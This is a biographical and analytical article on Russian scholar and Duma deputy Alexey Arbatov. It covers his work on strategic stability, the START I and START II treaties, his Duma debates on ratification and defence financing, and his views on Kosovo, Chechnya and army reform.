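# Alexey Arbatov: scholar, Duma deputy and advocate of nuclear arms control

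## Education, early research and the START I talks, 1973 to 1993

Alexey Arbatov (also spelled Alexei; born 1951) is a Russian scholar of nuclear strategy and a former member of parliament. He advised the Soviet delegation at the talks on START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. From 1994 to 2003 he sat in the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, for the liberal party Yabloko. He heads the Center for International Security at IMEMO, a research institute in Moscow. For most of his career he has returned to the question of how two nuclear powers can arrange their forces so that neither gains by striking first. His record matters because he worked on this question as an adviser to negotiators and a legislator as well as a scholar, and because he published enough for readers to compare his judgments with later events.

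### A Soviet education in American strategy

Arbatov studied at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), the Foreign Ministry's university. PIR Center, a Russian think tank on whose advisory board he sits, says in its biography *Arbatov, Alexey G* that he found his subject in his first year at university, when he read Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). Kissinger argued that the threat of all-out nuclear war was too blunt a tool for American diplomacy and that Washington should prepare for limited wars, including limited nuclear ones.

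In 1976 Arbatov defended his thesis for the Candidate of Sciences degree, roughly equal to a Western PhD, on the American concept of "national security" and US nuclear missile policy in the 1960s. He became a doctor of historical sciences in 1982, at 31, with a thesis on the strategic balance and military policy of the 1970s. This higher Soviet degree required a second, larger thesis and was usually earned well into a career. PIR Center dates his graduation from MGIMO to 1973, but ISODARCO's *Alexei Arbatov*, a CV from an international school on disarmament, gives 1972. PIR Center also places his postgraduate course at IMEMO, while some other summaries credit his doctoral work to MGIMO.

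Arbatov worked from 1976 at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), part of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. ISODARCO lists him as a research fellow until 1983, head of a section until 1985 and head of a department until 1994. Yabloko's *Alexei G. Arbatov* gives the same progression but adds the posts of senior researcher and leading specialist. In *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Lambeth (1990) ranked IMEMO and the Institute of the USA and Canada as the most important of the Academy's two dozen or more social science institutes. But Igor Glagolev, a former head of an IMEMO department, recalled that civilian researchers saw no Soviet military data, could discuss only foreign weapons, and wrote for the leadership only on request, typically with instructions to leave out recommendations.

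Those rules probably explain much of Arbatov's choice of topics. A student of nuclear strategy in Moscow in the 1970s could write in detail about American missiles but hardly at all about Soviet ones. In a 1988 interview that Lambeth quotes, Arbatov said that officials had treated the study of disarmament as a source of propaganda arguments for Soviet foreign policy.

His father, Georgy Arbatov, directed the Institute of the USA and Canada and advised Soviet leaders from Brezhnev to Gorbachev. Georgy had a separate quarrel with the military in 1990. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Georgi Arbatov*, that a general and an admiral had attacked him for urging deeper cuts in military spending, and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had then written two articles against him.

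In 1988 the New York publisher Praeger made Alexey Arbatov's research available to Western readers with *Lethal frontiers*, a translation of his 1984 Russian book on military-strategic parity and US policy. Parity means rough equality between the strategic nuclear forces of two states, and the Soviet Union reached it around 1970. According to the publisher's summary on AbeBooks, the book begins with the growth of American forces under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, then covers Washington's reaction to losing its nuclear lead and American attempts to find a use for nuclear weapons short of all-out war. Those attempts ranged from "flexible response", the 1960s policy of answering an attack at whatever level it came, to the doctrine of Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, who in 1974 wanted plans for limited strikes on selected targets. The publisher praised the book as free of the ideology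 and secrecy that usually spoiled Soviet work on the subject, although a historian of American policy could use open American sources and had much less need of Soviet secrets.

### The generals and the civilian analysts

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, allowed civilians to discuss Soviet forces in public. He also wanted "reasonable sufficiency", meaning forces large enough to defend the country without matching the West weapon for weapon. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut 500,000 troops without waiting for NATO to do the same.

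Arbatov used the opening early. In April 1988 he dismissed much of what Soviet institutes had written on security as "political lyric poetry" and called for professional analysis of particular weapons and strategies. Later that year he argued that military policy would fit the country's economy and diplomacy better if more people took part in making it. Then, in April 1989, he published "How Much Defense Is Sufficient?" in the Foreign Ministry's monthly journal, *International Affairs*. He proposed to

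- cut Soviet ground forces in the forward area by some two-thirds, and tactical aircraft drastically;
- reduce air defences significantly and give up the missile defence system around Moscow;
- return the navy to its former role of coastal defence;
- stop the costly practice of deploying several weapons for the same job.

Harry Gelman, another RAND analyst, considered it the most detailed plan for radical unilateral cuts yet published in the Soviet Union. Arbatov returned to the theme in a book, *Defensive Sufficiency and Security* (1990).

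Major General Yu. Liubimov of the General Staff Academy wrote the military's reply. *International Affairs* refused to print it, so he published it in the journal of the armed forces' political directorate as "On Sufficiency of Defense and an Insufficiency of Competence". Lambeth found the piece more angry than analytical, and took it as proof that Arbatov had damaged his relations with the General Staff beyond repair.

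Other officers had already made a better case against one-sided cuts. General Ivan Tretyak, who commanded the Air Defence Forces, said that Khrushchev's troop reductions in the 1950s had damaged Soviet defence and that the army still felt the effects thirty years later. General Lobov of the General Staff pointed out that Moscow had withdrawn 1,000 tanks and 20,000 soldiers from East Germany in 1980 and that NATO had not responded. Two colonels, answering a different pair of civilians who wanted to scrap more than 95 percent of Soviet nuclear warheads, objected that a force just large enough to inflict unacceptable damage would leave no reserve against a technical breakthrough and no protection against political blackmail. These are serious arguments, because a state that gives up weapons for nothing has less to trade and cannot quickly rebuild them if the other side's intentions change.

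Arbatov and the generals disagreed about whether Soviet forces so far exceeded defensive needs that the country could safely cut them unilaterally, and about who was qualified to judge. In 1989 General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, complained of "military theorists" who knew the army from a few films and books, but he also insisted that much military information had to stay secret. Aleksandr Savelyev, a colleague of Arbatov's at IMEMO, noticed that civilians could hardly learn more under these conditions. The Defence Ministry asked the institute for reports, gave little feedback, and regarded its scholars as incompetent. Arbatov had already conceded part of Moiseyev's charge in 1988, when he wrote that academic work on defence would remain one-sided and cut off from real life unless the government published more of its data. When he replied to Liubimov in the same military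 journal in November 1989, he ignored the insults and argued that the problems had become too complicated for the ministries to solve without outside opinions.

Lambeth judged that civilians who attacked the armed forces in public had almost certainly staked their careers on Gorbachev. He contrasted Arbatov's style with that of Andrei Kokoshin of the Institute of the USA and Canada, who held similar views but tried to build working relations with the General Staff. Lambeth's forecast was too gloomy. Gorbachev lost office in December 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, but Arbatov kept his department at IMEMO until he left for parliament. By then the Soviet retreat from Eastern Europe had made much of the argument about numbers moot.

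### Geneva and the meaning of strategic stability

During this quarrel, Arbatov also worked for the government. The Foreign Ministry had begun to take institute scholars to negotiations as technical advisers, and Arbatov and Savelyev represented IMEMO on the Soviet delegations to the START talks in Geneva and the talks in Vienna on conventional forces in Europe. According to PIR Center, Arbatov also served in a working group on the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that abolished US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. His influence is hard to judge. Neither Lambeth nor PIR Center credits him with a particular clause, and Lambeth saw no sign that the General Staff had opened its planning to civilians.

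The biggest obstacle at Geneva was missile defence. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a programme to develop defences, some of them based in space, against ballistic missiles. Moscow argued that such a shield would tempt Washington to strike first. Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from April 1989, describes how this dispute held up the talks in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. Gorbachev's government would reduce its missiles only if both countries pledged to stay in the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting missile defences, for ten years. The Americans offered seven at most and wanted an unconditional right to leave afterwards. At a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze dropped the demand for a binding pledge. The Soviet Union would sign START without one but reserve the right to withdraw from it if the United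 States broke the ABM Treaty.

The two arsenals also differed in composition. The Soviet Union relied mainly on land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), while the United States was stronger in submarines and bombers. Nazarkin attributes the difference to geography, since the Americans had air bases close to Soviet territory and free access to two oceans. So each delegation looked for rules that would restrict the other side more.

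The arms control agreements of the 1970s were based on parity. In *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*, Arbatov explained to Anufriev (2024) why parity had stopped being enough. During the 1970s and 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range nuclear cruise missiles and missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVs). Each side then had many more warheads than the other had missiles and bombers to destroy, so a disarming first strike became conceivable even under parity.

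An example with invented numbers shows how, even at parity, missiles with many warheads can give an advantage to whoever fires first. Each side has 1,000 ICBMs in silos, which are hardened underground launchers, and an attacker must aim two warheads at each silo to be confident of destroying it. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 missiles on the other side with 200 of its own and still have 800 left. With single-warhead missiles, an attacker that fires all 1,000 can destroy only 500 silos, and then has no missiles left while the other side has 500.

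Arbatov calls a relationship "strategically stable" when neither side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. He traces the definition to a joint statement on the talks that were to follow START I, which George H.W. Bush and Gorbachev issued at their Washington summit on 1 June 1990. He says he worked on the statement as an adviser in Geneva. He draws three principles from it, the first of which is to put fewer warheads on each missile or bomber.

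The next is priority for weapons that can survive an attack. Accurate warheads had made silos vulnerable by the 1980s, Arbatov told Anufriev, so a country that depends on silos can use its missiles only by striking first or by launching on warning, before the enemy's warheads explode. Launch on warning leaves leaders minutes to decide, based on sensors that sometimes raise false alarms. Leaders can wait if their missiles are on submarines at sea or mobile launchers, which can survive an attack. Lastly, the two sides have to agree on a relation between offensive and defensive weapons. A defence too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, and a government that expected this would have more reason to strike first.

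Viktor Koltunov, a retired major general and former deputy chief of the General Staff's treaty department, objects that the 1990 statement does not define strategic stability and that nobody at the time had set out to define it. Arbatov respects Koltunov, whom he credits with a large personal contribution to START I, and partly agrees. He told Anufriev that the document was long and disorganised because it was a compromise between two governments and apparently between factions inside each. But he thinks a careful reader can still find the definition in it. The presidents promised to reduce arms in a way that would enhance strategic stability, and immediately afterwards they agreed to concentrate on removing the incentives for a first strike. Arbatov interprets removing those incentives as the goal, and the measures on warheads and survivability as the means.

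Koltunov has the stronger case on the wording. The text at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990) lists removing first-strike incentives alongside reducing the concentration of warheads and favouring survivable systems, and gives all three equal rank. An earlier sentence includes it among the means of achieving stability and the other aims of the talks. Arbatov himself placed it above the other measures. His reconstruction is still reasonable, because the listed measures make most sense together if their common purpose is to remove the advantage of firing first, and the text contains no rival idea of what stability might be. However, he cannot show from the document that both governments accepted his formula as a definition.

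In the statement, Bush and Gorbachev also said the next round of talks should address "heavy missiles and MIRVed ICBMs", which were the core of the Soviet force. In a companion statement, also at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, they told their negotiators to have START I ready for signature by the end of 1990. The treaty was not signed until 31 July 1991, when the Soviet side repeated that it might withdraw if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Arbatov then joined a working group for START II, the January 1993 treaty under which Russia and the United States were to eliminate every ICBM with more than one warhead.

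## The fight over START II in the State Duma

Arbatov was elected to the State Duma in December 1993, 1995 and 1999, and sat throughout with Yabloko, then led by Grigory Yavlinsky. He served on the Defence Committee, but sources disagree about when he became its deputy chairman. PIR Center gives 1995. Yabloko says he headed a subcommittee on international security and arms limitation from 1995, and lists him as deputy chairman only after the 1999 election. Yabloko's date is probably too late, because a June 1999 notice in *What was new on START Web site* (1999), from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, already lists him as deputy chair.

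George H.W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. Yeltsin sent it to the Duma in 1995, but the deputies did not vote on it until April 2000.

### What the treaty asked of Russia

START I had limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. START II lowered the limit to between 3,000 and 3,500, of which submarines could carry at most 1,750. Its ban on land-based missiles with more than one warhead hurt Russia far more than the United States.

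The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) explains how the treaty's limits affected the two countries differently. A country could convert a land-based missile to carry a single warhead, but only if that meant removing no more than four. Most American MIRVed ICBMs carried three warheads, so the United States could remove two and keep the missiles. Most of Russia's carried ten, so Russia had to destroy them, including the heavy SS-18s at the core of its force. Submarine missiles could keep their multiple warheads, and most of the American force was at sea. To get back to 3,500 warheads, Russia would have had to build several hundred single-warhead missiles or a new fleet of submarines, but it lacked the money for either.

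Arbatov agreed that the treaty was lopsided. He told Anufriev in 2024 that the ban had struck Russia in its most sensitive spot. By his account, the Americans imposed it on a weak country, Russian diplomats resisted, and Yeltsin ordered them to sign without understanding what was at stake. Yet the ban also served his first principle of strategic stability, which was to put fewer warheads on each missile. His recorded arguments for ratification relied much more on money and numbers than on this principle.

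### The case against ratification

Lev Rokhlin, a general who chaired the Defence Committee, calculated in 1996 that Russia would need 500 to 700 new missiles just to reach the level the treaty allowed. He put the cost of the missiles, silos and infrastructure at $40 billion to $50 billion. In a report that year, the Communist faction, the treaty's main opponent, complained that START II left the structure of the American force almost intact. It argued that, with the conventional army falling apart, only nuclear weapons could protect Russia from a large-scale attack and keep it a great power.

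Anton Surikov, an analyst at the Russian Defence Studies Institute, focused on the warheads that the United States would remove from its missiles and keep. He told Khasidov in *NATO Bashes On* (1995) that the American capacity to reload quickly would be five times Russia's. In 1998 he and Alexei Podberezkin wrote that 2,000 American warheads would sit in storage, ready to go back on their launchers. Russia, having destroyed its missiles, would have nothing to reload. Surikov thought this gap would expose Russia to nuclear blackmail. He added that Russians had overlooked the treaty's flaws in January 1993 because they expected friendship with the United States, and that NATO's plans to expand eastward had ended that hope.

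The Communists also expected the United States to start building a missile defence across its whole territory as soon as Russia had scrapped its missiles with many warheads, which are a cheap way to overwhelm such a defence. Yuri Maslyukov, a Communist and former deputy, warned the faction in June 1998 that Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010, and that even a limited defence could then put Russia's ability to retaliate in doubt.

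The critics also proposed an alternative, in which Russia could extend the service lives of its SS-18s, build a new factory for heavy missiles (the old one was in Ukraine) and put three warheads on the new Topol-M, which was designed to carry one. Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, gave them some support in *The Russian Strategic Forces* (1998). He estimated that Russia might keep about 4,000 warheads without substantial effort, and considered this a realistic alternative to ratification.

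### Arbatov's answer

In March 1998 Arbatov and Colonel Petr Romashkin, of the Yabloko faction's staff, published an article arguing that there was "no alternative" to ratification. It appeared as "Opinion 2", opposite an "Opinion 1" by Podberezkin and Surikov. According to the Congressional Research Service, Arbatov and Romashkin argued that Russia's Soviet-era missiles would wear out during the next decade and that the country could not afford to extend and replace them all. Its forces would therefore fall to roughly 1,500 warheads whatever the Duma did, while the United States could easily stay at START I levels. Rejecting the treaty would free the United States from any duty to reduce its forces and would save hardly any Russian missiles.

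Arbatov and Romashkin valued START II chiefly as the way to START III. Yeltsin and Bill Clinton had agreed on the outline of START III at Helsinki in March 1997, with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, but the United States would not open negotiations until Russia had ratified START II. Arbatov and Romashkin wanted START III to bring the Americans down to about 1,500 warheads, and suggested that it could also require both sides to destroy their stored warheads.

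Podberezkin and Surikov replied in April 1998 that the Helsinki outline was not binding. They argued that the United States benefited so much from START II that it had little reason to replace it, and that Russia might end up with only START II.

Both camps accepted that the treaty favoured the Americans and that Russia was short of money. They disagreed about whether Russia could afford to match the United States without a treaty, and about whether START III would follow. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies identified a weakness in Arbatov's reasoning on START III. If Russia was going down to 1,500 warheads regardless, it was hard to see why the Americans would make concessions to get it there. The centre nevertheless thought that Russia had no realistic alternative, and that a quick START III was possible until Washington announced in January 1999 that it wanted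 to change the ABM Treaty.

### Delays, and a law on financing

The treaty's supporters also had to overcome indifference. In June 1998 the organisers of a briefing at the General Staff expected more than 150 deputies, but fewer than 50 came. Many deputies did not want to help Yeltsin after he had forced them to accept Sergei Kiriyenko as prime minister that April.

Others refused to vote until they knew how the government would pay for the nuclear forces that remained. Arbatov had asked for the plans and the costs in March 1997, saying that the Duma could not prepare for ratification without them. In December 1998 the Communists held up the debate because there was still no draft financing law. The Duma met this demand in June 1999 by passing a law on financing state defence orders for the strategic nuclear forces. PIR Center credits Arbatov with initiating the law, which came into force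 on 17 July.

By then the deputies had twice called off a debate in protest at Western air strikes, on Iraq in December 1998 and on Yugoslavia in March 1999.

### What parity would cost

In May 2000, a month after the vote, Arbatov presented the figures behind his case in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, a talk at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. He compared the cost of maintaining Russia's strategic forces for ten years at each treaty's level.

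| Level of forces | Ten-year cost | Roubles per year | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I (6,000 to 7,000 warheads) | $33 billion | 95 billion | 65% |
| START II (about 3,000) | $26 billion | 75 billion | 51% |
| START III (about 2,000) | $14 billion | 40 billion | 28% |

The dollar figures are his. He also gave the START I cost as 950 billion roubles, which implies a rate of about 29 roubles to the dollar, and the other rouble figures are converted at that rate. Measured against that year's defence budget of 146 billion roubles, they give almost exactly the 65, 50 and 27 percent he quoted.

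His May figures do not match what he had said the day before the vote. In Interfax's *START-2 to Reduce Russia's Expenditures*, he claimed that forces at the START II level would cost 30 billion roubles a year, half as much as at the START I level. In the May figures, START II forces would cost 75 billion a year, a saving of only about a fifth. Those figures include command and communications systems, which may explain part of the gap. But they show a saving of half or more only under START III, a treaty his opponents said would never come.

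His position on affordability shifted too. In April he told Interfax that Russia "simply will not be able" to reach parity without treaties. In Washington he conceded that it could keep parity even at START I levels if it raised defence spending from 2.8 to 3.5 percent of national product and cut the armed forces by about 30 percent. (The Carnegie transcript describes a cut from 1.2 million to "80,000 men", but the version in *Alexei Arbatov Remarks on US-Russia Arms Control* (2000) gives 800,000, which fits the percentage.) Arbatov thought this undesirable, preferring to spend the money on a volunteer army and better living standards than on weapons Russia must never use.

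This claim is weaker than the one he made before the vote, but more convincing. The Communists were right that Russia could keep a large nuclear force if it wanted one badly enough. But that force would have taken 65 percent of the present budget and left almost nothing for the conventional army, whose collapse was one of the Communists' reasons for wanting more missiles.

### The vote of April 2000

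In December 1999 the Communists lost ground in the parliamentary elections, and on the last day of the year Yeltsin resigned. His successor, Vladimir Putin, came to the Duma on 14 April 2000 to argue for the treaty. According to Arbatov, Putin told the deputies that in ten years the American capacity to retaliate after a first strike would be 15 times Russia's if the United States stayed at START I levels while Russia's forces shrank. It would be three times Russia's under START II and about equal under START III. These estimates supported ratification, but they also supported the critics' fear of being left with START II alone.

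Gennady Zyuganov, the Communist leader, had called ratification "national treason" and compared it to the 1938 Munich agreement, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. The treaty needed 226 votes to pass. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Delay Forced on US NMD Decision* (2000) records that it received 288, with 131 against, 4 abstentions and 27 deputies absent.

Arbatov had expected START II to pass by a margin of 20 or 30 votes. The margin was 62, and he explained why in Washington. Four groups, including Yabloko, had 123 votes and would have backed the treaty under any circumstances. The Communists and their Agrarian allies had 121 and would always have opposed it. Another 155 votes came from Unity, People's Deputy and Vladimir Zhirinovsky's nationalists, who in his view voted yes because the Kremlin told them to. He was sure that 70 percent of these deputies would otherwise have voted no. In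 that case the treaty would have won about 170 votes and failed.

Arbatov called this "manipulated" democracy and thought it lucky that President Putin favoured arms control. He warned that if Putin turned against it, 70 to 80 percent of the Duma would follow him.

In the same talk Arbatov said that the figures on cost and American superiority had persuaded many deputies. This is hard to reconcile with his head count, and outside observers gave more weight to the head count. In *Russian Duma Approves START II, Implications Unclear*, the Jamestown Foundation judged the government's arguments no more compelling than before and attributed the result to the Duma's new membership. Bleek (2000), in *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*, also cited Putin's open support. Defence Minister Igor Sergeyev and other officials had been making Arbatov's argument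 for years. It is easier to credit Arbatov with the financing law than with the vote.

A week later the Duma approved the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, by 298 votes to 74. Arbatov said deputies saw this largely as a symbolic gesture, since the treaty could not enter into force until the United States and several other countries ratified it. Russia was observing a moratorium on tests anyway and could resume them if another country did. Ratification also helped to secure money for maintaining warheads without testing them. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

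### A treaty that never entered into force

The Duma approved START II with conditions, which are listed in the text of the law in the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000). Article 2 gave Russia the right to withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty or if nuclear weapons appeared on the territory of new NATO members. Article 4 set the end of 2003 as the deadline for START III. The English translation says Russia would reconsider START II if the parties concluded the new treaty, but it seems to be missing a "not". Arbatov explained that Russia would reconsider START II if they did not conclude it.

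Under Article 9, which proved the most important, Russia would not exchange the documents that bring a treaty into force until the Senate had approved a set of agreements signed in New York in September 1997. One of them moved the deadline for the reductions from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. Others distinguished the long-range missile defences that the ABM Treaty restricted from the shorter-range ones it allowed.

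The Senate had approved the original START II in 1996. In a talk in May 2000, *Alexei Arbatov on START/ABM*, Arbatov said that Russia and the United States had therefore ratified "absolutely different treaties". Members of Congress had just told him that Clinton would not submit the 1997 agreements and that the Senate would reject them if he did. Clinton never submitted them.

Arbatov therefore proposed a bargain. Russia would let the United States build a missile defence base in Alaska and later perhaps a second in North Dakota, as long as the expansion ended there. In exchange, START III would set a ceiling of 1,500 warheads and let Russia put multiple warheads on the Topol-M. START II banned this kind of missile, and it conflicted with Arbatov's own principles of stability. He now asked for it because it was the cheapest way for Russia to maintain 1,000 to 1,500 warheads.

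Neither government took up such a deal. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, and a day later Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The treaty never entered into force, although in the translation of his 2024 conversation with Anufriev, Arbatov says it did so in 2000. Either he misremembered or the translation is wrong.

### The Moscow Treaty and the two sides' predictions

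Russia and the United States never concluded START III either. In May 2002 Putin and George W. Bush signed the much shorter Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Arbatov expected the Duma to approve it easily, but the deputies postponed the vote because of the American invasion of Iraq.

Arbatov told Labetskaya (2003), in *United States Will Ask Russia, Europe and the UN for Help*, that the treaty had no counting rules, inspections or timetable, and that as a specialist he found it "an insult to my intelligence". As a politician he still wanted it ratified when the time was right. He argued that Russia's arsenal would fall below the limits for lack of money, so the treaty restricted only the Americans, who without it might have five warheads for every Russian one in a decade. Vladimir Lukin, another Yabloko deputy, was more positive,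 saying that the treaty benefited Russia no less than the United States because it preserved the strategic balance.

The Duma ratified the Moscow Treaty on 14 May 2003 by 294 votes to 134, according to VOA's *Russian Duma Ratifies Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003). Arbatov told Ozerova (2003), in *A Nuclear Bomb in Stars and Stripes*, that the treaty was "better than nothing". He predicted that Russia would have 1,000 to 1,500 warheads in ten years.

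He was right about that. In September 2012 Russia declared about 1,500 deployed warheads under New START, a later treaty that counts each bomber as one warhead. The critics of START II had hoped to keep many more. But the United States declared only about 1,700, which undermines Arbatov's other argument, that only a treaty would make the Americans reduce their arsenal. Bush had announced cuts to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads in November 2001, before there was a treaty, and the treaty he then signed could hardly have forced him to make them.

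Arbatov's opponents judged American diplomacy better than he did. They had said that START III might never be agreed and that Washington would not accept the limits on missile defence for long, and both predictions came true. The Moscow Treaty also did not limit stored warheads. Without START II, Russia kept some of its SS-18s and later deployed a version of the Topol-M with several warheads, much as the critics had recommended. Ratification did Russia no harm, because the conditions in the law kept START II from taking effect until the Americans had approved the rest of the package.

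## Army reform, Chechnya and civilian control of the military

Arbatov wanted Russia to spend less on missiles so that it could afford to reform its army. On the Defence Committee he argued for a smaller force of paid volunteers, a larger and more transparent defence budget, and parliamentary control over how the ministry spent it. Two wars in 1999 made this harder. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in the spring, and in the autumn Russia sent its army back into Chechnya, a North Caucasus republic that had governed itself since the first Chechen war of 1994 to 1996.

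### Kosovo and an American reply

Kosovo was a Serbian province where about 90 percent of the people were Albanian. After a year of fighting there between Serbian forces and Albanian guerrillas, NATO bombed Yugoslavia, of which Serbia was the main part, for 78 days without authorisation from the UN Security Council. In *The Kosovo Crisis* (2000), a paper for the Atlantic Council in Washington, Arbatov called the bombing outright aggression and a violation of the UN Charter and the 1997 agreement on cooperation between NATO and Russia.

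He also denied that the war was humanitarian in purpose or effect. He wrote that the West had done nothing when some 300,000 Serbs were driven out of the Krajina region of Croatia during the Bosnian war. He maintained that the organised mass expulsion of Albanians in Kosovo began only after the first air strikes. The Albanian figures cited in his own paper, of 400,000 to 500,000 refugees and about 1,500 dead in the summer of 1998, weaken this point.

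David Acheson, a former president of the Atlantic Council, wrote a commentary published with the paper. He agreed that the bombing had provoked Serbian revenge on Albanian civilians, and he found the legal criticism partly valid. But he thought Arbatov had avoided the main question of what outsiders should do when a government supports mass murder inside its own borders and a veto blocks the Security Council. Acheson argued that the UN should have the first but not the exclusive right to authorise force, so that a regional organisation could act if the Council failed to.

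Arbatov compared intervention without a UN Security Council mandate to shooting a criminal because the court seems too slow. The comparison is imperfect, because a court eventually reaches a verdict, while a veto can block a Council decision permanently. But Arbatov feared the power that Acheson's rule would give NATO to decide for itself that the Council had failed and then start bombing. He expected Washington to encourage the break-up of Yugoslavia if its president, Slobodan Milosevic, stayed in office. Milosevic fell in October 2000, but Montenegro still left in 2006 and Kosovo declared independence in 2008.

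### What the two wars did to Russian doctrine

Arbatov wrote *The Transformation of Russian Military Doctrine* (2000) for the Marshall Center, a US-German institute for security studies. In it he argued that Russian leaders had drawn brutal lessons from Kosovo. They had concluded that force works if a state uses it massively, that negotiations are useful mainly as cover, and that a government can accept heavy civilian deaths to spare its own soldiers, provided it controls the news. Arbatov deplored these lessons and thought Russia had applied all of them in Chechnya.

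The government also learned in the Chechen wars that interior troops and police, who lacked heavy weapons, could not defeat well-armed guerrillas, so it used the army. The new doctrine of April 2000 openly provided for this. Arbatov warned that without strict legal rules the precedent could end in dictatorship by a president or a general.

Arbatov probably gave Kosovo too much weight as a cause of the second Chechen war. Fighters from Chechnya had invaded neighbouring Dagestan in August 1999, and bombs in apartment blocks killed about 300 people in Russian cities the next month. These attacks gave Moscow reasons to act regardless of what NATO had done. Kosovo better explains why the Russian public became willing to tolerate massive force and why the Kremlin was indifferent to Western criticism.

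The doctrine's effect on plans for a war with NATO is clearer. It reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against a large conventional attack "in critical situations". Russia had accepted first use in 1993, but few people then took the possibility of an attack from the West seriously. Defence Minister Igor Rodionov, who wanted to prepare for a major war with NATO, had lost his post after a conflict with Yeltsin. After March 1999 the General Staff discussed such a war in earnest.

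Arbatov described how NATO could destroy Russia's nuclear deterrent within days or weeks by bombing missile bases and command posts selectively, so that no single strike justified a suicidal nuclear reply. The military therefore did not want to rely on nuclear weapons alone, and also sought better air defences, fighters and naval missiles. These needed only to inflict enough losses to make NATO either stop or escalate to a full-scale war with a ground offensive, in which a Russian nuclear threat would be more credible.

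Russia could not pay for all this. Arbatov put the cost of the Chechen war at about 50 billion roubles a year, out of a defence budget of 146 billion. He calculated that if the war went on and spread, Russia would have barely 1,000 strategic warheads by 2010 and nothing for defence against a NATO air campaign. He set out five options, all assuming that the war would end and defence spending would rise to 3.5 percent of national product.

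| Option | Troops | Strategic warheads in ten years | Forces for local conflicts | Defence against a NATO air campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 million | 1,500 | Larger | Minimal |
| B | 1.2 million | 2,000 to 2,500 | Minimal | Almost none |
| C | 0.8 million | 3,000 | Larger | Minimal |
| D | 0.8 million | 2,000 | Moderate | Moderate |
| E | 0.8 million | 1,500 | Larger | Larger |

Arbatov preferred option E. His figures show why the size of the army mattered more than the size of the budget. If upkeep still took 70 percent of spending, as it had in the late 1990s, raising the budget to 180 billion roubles would increase the sum for weapons and research from about 44 billion to 54 billion. If Russia also cut the army by a third and reduced upkeep to 50 to 55 percent, that sum would be 81 to 90 billion.

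He advised the United States to object to the Chechen war in private, because public pressure only strengthened support for the war in Russia. He recommended that NATO tacitly agree not to expand for several years and not to fight outside its territory without the Security Council's approval. He thought Russia should end its large offensives in Chechnya and plan joint peacekeeping with NATO as an equal. NATO nevertheless invited seven more countries to join in November 2002, including the three Baltic states.

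### A smaller army and an open budget

By 2003 Russia had more money, but Arbatov thought the army would use it up. He told Gordyenko (2003), in *The Defence Minister Surrounded by Generals*, that the forces still had a million servicemen and 800,000 civilian employees, and that more than 70 percent of the budget went to upkeep. The rest was too little for training and new weapons. Volunteers also cost more than conscripts, so Russia could pay for a volunteer army only if it had fewer soldiers or a bigger budget, and preferably both.

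In September he called for defence spending to rise from 2.7 to 3.5 percent of national product. (Yabloko's *The military budget of the country should be bigger and made more transparent* (2003) has "35%", evidently a misprint.) He said the increase would do good only if the budget was open, and complained that 90 percent of the information on military policy was secret. Deputies could not tell whether the ministry was spending money on reform or on keeping the old army going. They changed only 1 or 2 percent of the military budget, and Arbatov said the Duma was pretending to have influence. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general at IMEMO, added that secrecy protected the ministry from criticism.

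In September 2002 Finance Minister Alexei Kudrin told the Duma that the government was ready to declassify 90 percent of the defence budget, according to Interfax's *Russian government ready to declassify 90% of defense budget* (2002). That figure is not quite comparable with Arbatov's 90 percent, which referred to military policy as a whole. But in November 2003 a politician quoted by Novaya Gazeta (2003) said that the 2004 budget increased spending on every secret military item.

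Openness would not have been enough without civilians to use the information. Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov was officially a civilian, but Arbatov told Gordyenko that a lone civilian inevitably becomes a hostage of the generals around him. The branches of the armed forces answered to the General Staff, which gave Ivanov a single opinion. Arbatov wanted the minister to have a large staff of civilian and military advisers who could offer him alternatives.

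Arbatov's law on financing the nuclear forces took effect in 1999. Yabloko also lists his amendments to that year's budget and his bill on civilian control of the military, but gives no outcome for either. His complaints in 2003 suggest that the Duma never passed the civilian control bill.

### The General Staff and "yesterday's war"

Putin approved the General Staff's plan to hire only about 25 percent of the rank and file on contract and conscript the rest. In Novaya Gazeta's *Until the Election the Duma Will Not Allow the Next Generation* (2003), Arbatov explained that the generals next wanted to abolish student deferrals because the number of young men was about to fall steeply. Most of the Defence Committee agreed. Yabloko would accept a mixture of conscripts and volunteers for only a year or two, as a transition.

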